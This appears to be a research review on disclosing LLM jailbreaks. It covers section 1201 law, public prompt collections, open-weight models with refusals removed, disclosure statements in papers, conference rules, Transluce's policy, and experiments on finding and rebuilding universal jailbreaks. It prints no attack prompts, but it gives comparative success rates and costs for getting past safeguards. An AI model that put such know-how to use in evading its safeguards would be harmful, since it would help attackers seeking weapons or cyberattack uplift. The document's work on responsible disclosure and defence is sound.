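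In the United States, section 1201 prohibits trafficking in any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its supplier for circumvention. This wording is broad enough to cover a prompt, which, like code, is speech that makes a machine do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted the code of a program for decrypting DVDs, even though it accepted that code is a form of speech.

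The trafficking rule applies only if the product bypasses a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. If the Copyright Office is right that jailbreak prompts don't do this, selling them is not trafficking, however they are advertised. But the advertisement could be enough to make the seller liable if a court accepts Microsoft's theory that filters are access controls. A civil claim does not require proof that the seller meant to break the law. A criminal charge requires a profit motive, so someone who gives prompts away cannot be prosecuted under this rule. The exemption that AI researchers sought in 2024 would not have protected anyone who distributed tools, because these exemptions cover circumvention and not trafficking.

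### Prompts and attack code given away

People who post jailbreaks for free, such as the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, do not profit from hiding them from developers. Developers can train classifiers on a public collection of prompts, and small companies that cannot afford professional testing can use it to test their products. However, attackers can find the same prompts with a search engine, and posting them does not guarantee that developers will fix the weaknesses. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities and other public sources from December 2022 to December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

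Researchers sometimes add to these collections. Lin and colleagues released 182 jailbreak prompts recovered from criminal services and free projects, after reporting their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT. The release gave defenders a sample of what attackers used, but it also gave everyone prompts that some sellers had been charging for. In March 2024, about 70% of the projects on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available. Controlled sharing would have preserved most of the benefit to defenders.

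Companies give away attack code too. In 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, a free program that automates red-teaming of generative AI, less than a year before it sued Storm-2139 over software for getting around Microsoft's filters. PyRIT is easy to distinguish from that software because it comes without stolen keys and Microsoft offers it for testing systems that the user is responsible for. Even so, a free download comes with no check on who uses it. The more an attack program relies on ready-made prompts that work on current models, the more the objections to public prompt collections apply to it. A program that runs the tests but leaves users to supply the attacks is less useful to beginners.

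### Open-weight models with refusals removed

Altered open-weight models spread even more freely than prompts. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers. Makers released about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month afterwards.

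The same researchers found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. A single AI classifier sorted the models and applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The figures count repositories, which may include duplicates, rather than victims. An earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model labelled "uncensored" will not necessarily answer everything.

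Those who distribute these models can make the same ownership argument that device jailbreakers made. It is stronger here than for hosted chatbots because users run the model on their own machines and many licences allow them to change it. Users may also want help with adult fiction or lawful security work that the original model refuses. The supply offences are hard to apply because people who alter their own copy of a model have not broken into anything, though a distributor who intends the model for hacking or fraud could still be liable.

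Critics reply that the harm falls on people who never agreed to the experiment, and that nobody can withdraw the models later. One account that published 936 compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says downstream copies are still circulating. Three accounts made just over half of all the compressed copies, so the researchers think changes at a few redistributors would affect availability more than action against the many original producers. The effect might not last, because much of this work is automated and others could take it over. Safeguards that survive modification would help more, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered the technical methods for open-weight models still immature. It did note evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data makes misuse harder.

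Academic researchers also release altered models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of ways to remove refusals, published most of its altered models openly because others had already released similar versions of the same originals. This is a better defence than claiming that somebody else would soon have done it, since the alternatives already exist. But for four of the nine originals, the researchers had not measured how often the existing versions still refused. If those versions still refuse many requests, releasing a more thorough one adds to what an attacker can do.

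The study withheld its altered versions of Google's Gemma 2 because Google's terms forbid attempts to circumvent safety filters, even though other people's altered versions were already public. For OLMo 2, the only original model with no known public altered version, it required users to request access but approved every request automatically. The study thus restricted Gemma 2 more because of its licence than it restricted OLMo 2 because of the risk. The OLMo release added the most to what was already available, so the case for having a person check who was asking was strongest there.

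## What published jailbreak papers disclose and withhold

Researchers who publish a jailbreak often add a short ethics statement about whom they warned and what they withheld. These statements are the fullest public record of the field's norms, although they are self-reported.

### How often papers mention disclosure

No one appears to have systematically audited jailbreak papers alone, but audits of two neighbouring fields found that researchers rarely report having warned a model's developer.

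*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language models. Forty-one did not discuss ethics at all, and none clearly stated that the researchers had warned a developer before publishing. This is partly because many of the papers attacked older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so a warning would have achieved little. But papers that attacked newer commercial models did not mention a warning either. The search terms favoured other kinds of attack, such as planting a hidden trigger in a model, so the sample is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

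*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) audits 54 papers, published from 2023 to 2026, whose authors had built AI agents that break into computer systems. Nine of the papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of these mentioned telling the developer. Happe and Cito think researchers treat such a bypass as a by-product of getting the agent to work, which would explain why they don't think to report it. In three other papers, researchers had contacted developers about dangerous abilities they had seen in a model.

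The same audit found that 31 of the papers recognised that criminals might misuse the agent, but only eight took a concrete step against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Almost all of them (91%) described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network. These precautions do not stop someone who downloads the agent from using it to attack a hospital. Twenty-one papers released their code and six more printed the prompts.

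The two audits judge openness differently. Happe and Cito count released code as a risk, but Lent and colleagues fault papers that lack it, because defenders then have to rebuild the attack before they can test against it. Over a third of the papers in the earlier audit had no usable public code. A researcher who wants to follow both standards has to consider who would gain most from the release of each file.

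### Two early precedents

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automated way to find jailbreaks. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and then released their code. They argued that the technique was straightforward, that similar techniques had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would have discovered it.

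Before describing the attack publicly in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* in April 2024, Anthropic briefed other AI companies and academics in confidence and added protections to its own models. It thought others would probably discover such a simple attack soon. It also said that models did not yet pose catastrophic risks, though future ones might.

Both teams partly justified publishing by arguing that somebody else would soon have found the attack, an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject. Anthropic's second reason is better, but it depends on what models could do in 2024, so researchers reusing it have to check what current models can do. Anthropic could also repair its own model before announcing the weakness, whereas an outside researcher has to persuade the developer to do so.

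### Whom researchers told and what they withheld

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) present programs that generate jailbreaks, while *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) presents a new jailbreak method. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports successful attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measures how well safeguards hold up over a conversation of up to ten exchanges.

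The other two papers in the table studied jailbreaks that were already known. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that produces standard tests for AI. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on others trained on the same data.

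| Paper | Developers told | Material withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful Prompt Laundering* | None mentioned in the ethics statement | The models' harmful output, which the team planned to delete | Publishing the method helps others build defences |
| *Automated jailbreak attack* | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, on 21 January 2026 | Harmful requests inside the templates; raw output, except for reviewers | Defenders can study the templates |
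| *ContextualJailbreak* | The affected developers, who receive the full set of templates | The full set of successful templates, from everyone else | Avoids making abuse easier |
| Owiredu-Ashley | None | Successful prompts and two of the five test tasks | Nothing new to report; exact wording could help attackers |
| Rivasseau | Anthropic in April and May 2026; OpenAI and Google in May | Code, until protections are in place | Gives companies time to respond |
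| Maple and colleagues | Industry partners consulted before release | Prompts, templates, code and the exact list of attacks | Avoids helping attackers; stops developers from tuning models to the test |
| *Identically Trained Language Models* | None mentioned in the impact statement | The models' answers and the text of the prompts | No new jailbreak; anyone with enough computing power could train the models |

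Withholding information protects the public only if attackers would find it hard to replace. *Automated jailbreak attack* replaces the harmful request in each template with a placeholder and describes the result as "desensitized". But the template is the part that gets past the safeguards, and attackers can supply their own request. In the paper's tests, the method succeeded more than 85% of the time against eight of nine models. The template is therefore close to a working bypass, and the placeholder mostly spares readers offensive text. *ContextualJailbreak*, which also presents a program that generates jailbreaks, is safer because it shares the templates only with the affected developers.

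Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts behind four successful jailbreaks in 15 conversations. However, the paper lists among its releases a large model trained to write attack prompts without refusing, and anyone able to run it could produce new prompts. The model was unreliable and still sometimes refused or lost track of its task, but a skilled user could improve it. If Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts to avoid helping attackers, the model needed at least as much protection.

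Owiredu-Ashley did not notify developers because the attacks used general approaches that researchers had already described. That is a reasonable argument against demanding an embargo, but a developer may not know that an old approach still works on its newest model. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt. Developers could not do much with a separate report of every success, but a short email saying which known approaches had worked on which model would take the researcher little time.

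Maple and colleagues show how much a paper can report without disclosing an attack. They found that adding jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they broke the results down by type of harm and attack. They restrict the underlying evidence to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Everyone else has to trust the measurements, even though these had known problems. The AI judges tended to classify safe answers as unsafe, and three models appeared safer under attack than without it. Several members of the team also work for companies that make or sell AI, so it matters who can become an authorised auditor.

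### The argument for open release

JailbreakBench, a public test collection from 2024, published the jailbreak prompts its researchers had gathered. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends that decision with three arguments. The code for most attacks is already public, so publishing the prompts gives attackers nothing they could not get otherwise. Developers can make models more robust by training them on the prompts. Threats that everyone understands are also easier to defend against than secret ones.

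The first two arguments are hard to combine. If a collection saves defenders the work of producing or finding prompts, it saves attackers the same work. Public code is also harder to use than a public prompt, because someone has to install the code, pay for computing time and check the results. The third argument is stronger, but it supports publishing an explanation of the attack more than it supports publishing every successful prompt. The case for open release is strongest when the prompts are old, the models they break are weak, or developers have already had the collection for some time.

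*Blind Compliance* also relies on the argument that the material is already public. It reprints part of a jailbreak that was circulating online in order to analyse the wording. Literary analysis is difficult without quotation, so it has a better reason to print a prompt than a paper that only reports success rates. But it again removes the examples of harmful content and prints the manipulation itself, when a few short quotations might have been enough.

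Withholding a paper's code may not keep an attack out of unskilled hands for long. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published papers into runnable attacks, and acknowledges in its impact statement that this may make misuse easier.

### When developers do not answer

Rivasseau describes in unusual detail how he tried to report a jailbreak. He sent his findings to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful reply and found no other official channel. He then wrote to individual safety researchers at addresses he found on Anthropic's papers. One answered, took a detailed report and promised to pass it on.

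Rivasseau reported his findings to OpenAI through its dedicated form on 20 May and heard back within days. He gave support staff detailed explanations and a verbatim transcript, and they thanked him and forwarded the findings to the responsible teams. Google did not reply to two reports he submitted the same day through Gemini's reporting feature.

A company can act on a report without answering it. By early June, the Gemini model Rivasseau had tested was giving shorter harmful answers, and Anthropic's new Fable 5 no longer allowed a setting the attack depended on. Rivasseau would like to believe that his report influenced Anthropic, but he does not claim to know. Without a reply, a researcher can't tell whether the company has fixed the weakness, is working on it, or never read the message, which makes it difficult to choose a publication date responsibly.

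One researcher's experience cannot establish how often this happens, and much of the broader evidence concerns other kinds of flaw. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study of a privacy flaw, researchers notified 28 language model providers in June 2025 and withheld the paper until November. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October. Some providers declined to act, and several never responded despite repeated messages.

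*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports a lower response rate among makers of smaller products. Its researchers contacted 67 vendors about ways to hijack AI email assistants through planted instructions, and 22 acknowledged the risk. These were all four makers of the underlying software frameworks and 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications. The flaws were still unfixed at publication, so the researchers withheld the catalogue numbers that would have helped attackers identify vulnerable products.

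Vendors' written policies are a poor guide to how they will respond to a reported flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 115 of the 264 vendors it examined had not updated their policies to address AI flaws, including Intel, Samsung, Zoom and the coding company Cursor. Yet Cursor had repaired a flaw that let an attacker run code through planted instructions. Reporting a weakness is therefore worth trying even if the policy does not mention AI, though the researcher may have no assurance of protection.

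### What conferences require of authors

Conferences have more power over academic researchers than developers do, because a rejected paper can delay a degree or a job. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but their requirements differ greatly.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Disclosure of vulnerabilities |
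|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No specific rule | Required | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

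"Conditional" means that a conference encourages the step or requires it only in certain cases, such as when researchers have found a vulnerability. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify everyone the work might affect, weigh the harms, and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the risks or list the ones that remain. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in one or two sentences, so authors have to guess what reviewers expect.

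The disclosure rules were written for software flaws, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under them. Happe and Cito recommend that researchers also report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer. If conferences adopted that wording, researchers would have to report a bypass rather than treat it as a by-product of the experiment.

Reviewers also want to check results. *Automated jailbreak attack* cites the open science policy of ACM CCS to explain why the team released its code and templates. Researchers can let reviewers check material without releasing it to the public, as the team did with its raw output. The team could have done the same with the templates.

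Machine-learning conferences rely more on standard forms. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026), which presents a technique for making one type of attack faster, proposes in its answer to release the code only for research, with access controls, and without harmful datasets or ready-to-run malicious scripts. This answer is useful because it names particular files and restrictions. But the question concerns what researchers release, so an author could answer it fully without having told any developer about the attack.

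ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks authors for a statement about the wider impact of their work. Its template has offered a one-sentence version for papers with nothing in particular to report. A jailbreak paper needs a fuller statement, but it is up to the reviewers to insist on one.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by writing about possible harms. Their figures support that doubt. Papers that recognised the danger of misuse were much more likely to include general security advice than papers that did not (52% compared with 9%). The difference was smaller for concrete steps (23% compared with 4%) and could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

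### Transluce's disclosure policy

Some organisations have begun to write their own disclosure rules instead of deciding separately for each paper. On 27 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the first version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 requires evaluators to have such a policy.

Transluce divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

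- it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable;
- malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift;
- "a specific technical fix exists" and is feasible.

Most weaknesses in safeguards don't qualify, but Transluce makes an exception for the most severe, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

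The third condition fits these jailbreaks badly because developers can often only make them less likely to succeed. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude some of the jailbreaks that Transluce names as examples. It is more sensible to count a partial repair as enough, since early warning is still useful if the developer can make an attack much harder.

Behavioural flaws include flattery of users, manipulation, hate speech, the sexual grooming of minors and poor responses to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

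This distinction is more useful than treating every finding as a software bug. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user can do harm without an attacker, so keeping the problem secret mainly prevents users and parents from avoiding the product. Most readers gain little protection from seeing a universal jailbreak prompt, but an attacker can use it. Some flaws belong in both categories. If a way of talking to a chatbot reliably makes it recruit for an extremist group, the public needs to know about the danger, but a recruiter could exploit the details.

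Transluce generally tells the developer about a new security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn companies that host the affected system and other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

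Transluce may indefinitely withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. It is particularly cautious about open-weight models. It can still give the developer more detail than it publishes.

Transluce may publish without first notifying a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy offering safe harbour. This exception protects evaluators who might be sued or lose access for sending a report, and gives companies a reason to offer better protection.

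The safe harbour condition could cover many companies. Transluce does not specify, for example, whether a safe harbour that excludes adversarial testing of models, like Anthropic's, is good enough. If Transluce skipped the warning, it would also harm the developer's users, who have no control over how the company treats researchers. It could avoid some of that harm by sending the warning through an intermediary, such as the CERT Coordination Center.

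Transluce also makes exceptions to protect private information and to keep some attack prompts secret so that it can check whether a repair works. A potentially much broader exception applies when Transluce signs a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model, because that agreement may prevent it from following the policy. Transluce promises to respect the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows, so the protection for the public depends on what it negotiates beforehand.

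### Sixty days compared with the software custom

Software researchers commonly give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used that deadline for more than a decade. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. The CERT Coordination Center's standard is 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, allows 120.

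Vendors often use most of the time they get to fix a flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release for fixed cases was between 96 and 119 days. A 60-day limit would have expired before most of these vendors had finished. However, the medians may be just below 120 days partly because vendors were working to a 120-day deadline, in which case a shorter one would produce faster fixes.

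The developer of a hosted model can reasonably be given less time, because its users do not have to install an update. The usual maximum in the EU's Code of Practice, 30 business days or about six weeks, is shorter still. But a new classifier needs testing, because one released too quickly may block many legitimate requests. Makers of products built on the model may also need time for their own changes.

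*Whisper Leak* shows how much the choice can matter. The paper names four companies that fixed the flaw. Two had done so by the end of August 2025, but Mistral finished in September and Microsoft in October, so a strict 60-day limit from the June reports would have exposed Mistral's and Microsoft's users before the fix. The researchers waited about five months, which gave the willing companies ample time but left users of the unresponsive ones unaware of the risk throughout.

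Transluce's limit also leaves room for judgement, because it applies only "generally" and the exception for dangerous information overrides it. For a severe jailbreak, Transluce might reasonably announce on the 60th day that the weakness exists and the developer has not fixed it. The policy does not require Transluce to publish the prompt.

### Ethics statements as evidence

Researchers write ethics statements partly to persuade reviewers, who can seldom check them. *Automated jailbreak attack* claims that its experiments strictly followed the providers' terms of service. Such terms usually forbid attacking the provider's safeguards, as these experiments did, and the paper does not mention any special permission. The researchers may have had permission, or may have meant only that they used ordinary paid accounts.

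A paper may say that its team notified a developer without revealing how detailed the report was, whether the right person received it, or what the developer would say in reply. Few papers offer as much detail as Rivasseau's, which supplies dates and describes each exchange, giving Anthropic, Google and OpenAI specific claims to dispute.

*Harmful Prompt Laundering* mentions no warning to developers in its ethics statement, but its researchers may have sent one. Happe and Cito treat such omissions as failures of reporting and make no accusation about conduct, which is appropriate given their evidence. A count based on published papers will also miss some of the most cautious decisions, because it excludes attacks that researchers judged too dangerous to publish at all.

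*[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 security papers, of which 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and found that readers could rarely understand the deeper ethical reasoning from the published text. Papers involving human subjects were more explicit, and most mentioned approval from an ethics board. Jailbreak researchers usually don't need this approval because they experiment on software, so often nobody outside the team has reviewed their plans before the work begins.

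Conferences could check some of these claims. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics rules at security and privacy conferences, notes that some conferences already have a research ethics committee. The committee could ask to see, in confidence, the dated report a team sent to a developer and any reply. It could also compare the files the team plans to release with those it claims to be withholding. But many researchers post their papers online before any conference has reviewed them, so the check would come too late to keep the attack private.

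## Experiments on whether withholding an attack slows misuse

Leaving a working jailbreak out of a paper makes misuse harder only if attackers cannot quickly find an equally good attack themselves, cannot rebuild the missing one from the paper's description, and would gain something by using it. Existing experiments offer evidence on each condition, though most had another purpose, such as comparing the security of different models.

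### Finding a jailbreak independently

In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI measured how easily someone could find universal jailbreaks in four leading models using techniques mostly from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It started with eight harmful requests per area and ran only the promising attacks on the full set of 72. To count as universal, an attack had to pass FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on the full set in at least one area.

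| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer drew on the same pool of techniques as the software but knew which ones tended to work. A paper that identifies the effective techniques could therefore save a beginner much of the trial and error, even if it contains no prompts.

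FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. That figure assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI also reports that anyone could find the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a web search. Many people could therefore probably produce their own jailbreak for Grok 4.5 if someone withheld one. As in the attacker-days example, withholding an attack prevents less misuse the more people already have it, though it can still stop those who would only paste in a finished prompt.

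None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the true success rate for each model could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of combinations could still work.

FAR.AI's automated graders were also more likely to undercount jailbreaks than to overcount them. When checked against human judgements of 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, and FAR.AI would not have called it universal.

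### Why AISI found jailbreaks that FAR.AI did not

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let testers use the model for long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

Both results can be right because AISI's testers had large advantages over FAR.AI's. FAR.AI left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers, because they tend to be more complex and expensive. OpenAI gave AISI information that a real attacker would not have: how its classifiers labelled each attempt as it happened, the reasoning of its safety monitor, and the exact wording of its policies.

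FAR.AI also tested a later version of the safeguards, starting the week after the launch on 9 July. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported.

Tests of the previous model, GPT-5.5, showed the same contrast. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the model, but AISI found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

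Neither organisation tested what a skilled attacker could do by adapting to the model's answers while seeing only what an ordinary customer sees. For a researcher deciding whether to withhold a jailbreak, the time such an attacker would take to find one matters more than either result.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team of specialists at AISI needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the difference reflects both better safeguards and the time an attacker saves when a published attack still works. The figures don't show how much each contributed. The team had also been attacking models for two years, and a novice might take far longer or never succeed.

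The same team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful content from it. Davies attributes such differences to how much effort companies have put into particular safeguards. Withholding a biological jailbreak for a well-defended model may therefore delay attackers substantially, while withholding one that produces insults from the same model hardly delays anyone.

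Attackers may not always need a jailbreak, and keeping one secret gives no protection against requests that a model will answer without it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts after its limited release, whereas the best models refused over 90%. FAR.AI used different requests, and the models it tested refused almost all of them until it applied a jailbreak.

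### Rebuilding an attack from a paper

A researcher who withholds code or prompts usually still describes the attack. To measure how much a published paper reveals, *Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working programs. The agents took an average of 28 minutes per attack, and nobody wrote any code by hand.

On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published figures. That average is close to zero partly because large differences cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. The system also made an extra repair attempt when an attack fell more than 10 points short, but not when it exceeded the published figure by as much, which pushed the average up.

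For 22 of the attacks, the agents could consult code that the original researchers had released. The other eight are a better guide to the effect of withholding code, because the agents had only the paper. The average success rate reported for these eight was 90%, and the rebuilt versions achieved about 86%.

The team also rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. The benefit of the code ranged from about 5 to 49 percentage points and was generally greatest for the most complicated attacks. The team chose some of the five because their rebuilt versions had improved most on the published results, so the average of about 20 points may overstate the benefit for attacks in general. Withholding the code of a complicated attack can still make it noticeably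 less reliable for someone who relies on automated tools.

In these experiments, the agents copied prompt templates word for word wherever the papers printed them, and many jailbreaks consist of little else. The results are therefore strong evidence that withholding code does little to slow misuse when the paper still prints its templates, for instance in an appendix. They don't show whether withholding the prompts and templates too, as Maple and colleagues did, would slow it.

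Most of the papers had also attacked GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. When the team ran all 30 rebuilt attacks against the newer GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average. Six never worked, but one succeeded 94% of the time. An attacker with a large collection of old attacks needs only one that works on the newer model.

FAR.AI's team did similar work to these agents by hand. They mostly took ideas from public prompts and wrote new versions, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared originals. They did not measure how well the originals worked, so that expectation remains an informed guess. But their success against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that specialists can turn public ideas into attacks that work on some current models.

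Developers can block a particular attack. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At first, the best one completed 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, but after further work on the safeguards it completed none. AISI still kept finding new jailbreaks from one round to the next.

If a developer's fix blocks only a particular prompt, publishing a full account of the method may be nearly as risky as it was before the fix. Publishing only the blocked prompt is also risky, since a skilled reader can work out the method from it.

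### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss using questions with known answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, a jailbreak cut the model's accuracy by up to 91%. Jailbreaks that worked equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced the quality of answers, and the loss was no smaller in more capable models.

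The last of these findings no longer holds for at least one family of models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology questions. The loss in performance shrank as the models became more capable, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly every attack when it had the most time to reason. The loss tended to persist on questions that required a lot of reasoning, and appeared substantial in a preliminary test of longer tasks that the model carried out as an agent.

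Most of those 28 jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers now in use, so an attacker could not just choose the one that least reduces the model's performance. However, one attack noted in the paper does get past deployed safeguards with little loss of performance. OpenAI obtained a similar result in cybersecurity. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the test tasks under the company's best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This was one attack on one set of tasks, but the tasks involved hundreds of steps, so jailbreaks do not always impair long agentic work.

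Many jailbreak papers report success rates without checking whether the answers are correct. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge check each step of an answer against web searches. On three of four public benchmarks, the judge rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of sampled answers that had earlier counted as successes. Some rejected answers contained false statements, and others gave steps in an order that could not work.

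The judge makes many mistakes. Wu and colleagues also gave it 154 answers that models had apparently made wrong on purpose, and it accepted 42.2% of them. That was still better than the five other methods they tried, which accepted between 57% and 96%.

FAR.AI's figures have the same weakness. Its graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but nobody systematically checked their accuracy. The 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 therefore make the model cooperate, but some may yield poor instructions. Timm and colleagues reply that developers cannot rely on bad answers for safety, because the loss of quality disappears as models improve. The evidence from Claude mostly supports them, except for the hardest reasoning.

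### What novices could do with unrestricted models

Even a correct answer helps only someone who can act on it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to deliver genes.

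The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants already had the unrestricted help that a jailbreak would at best have given them. The trial therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much a jailbreak could have helped these people with these tasks.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of those with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger proportion completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

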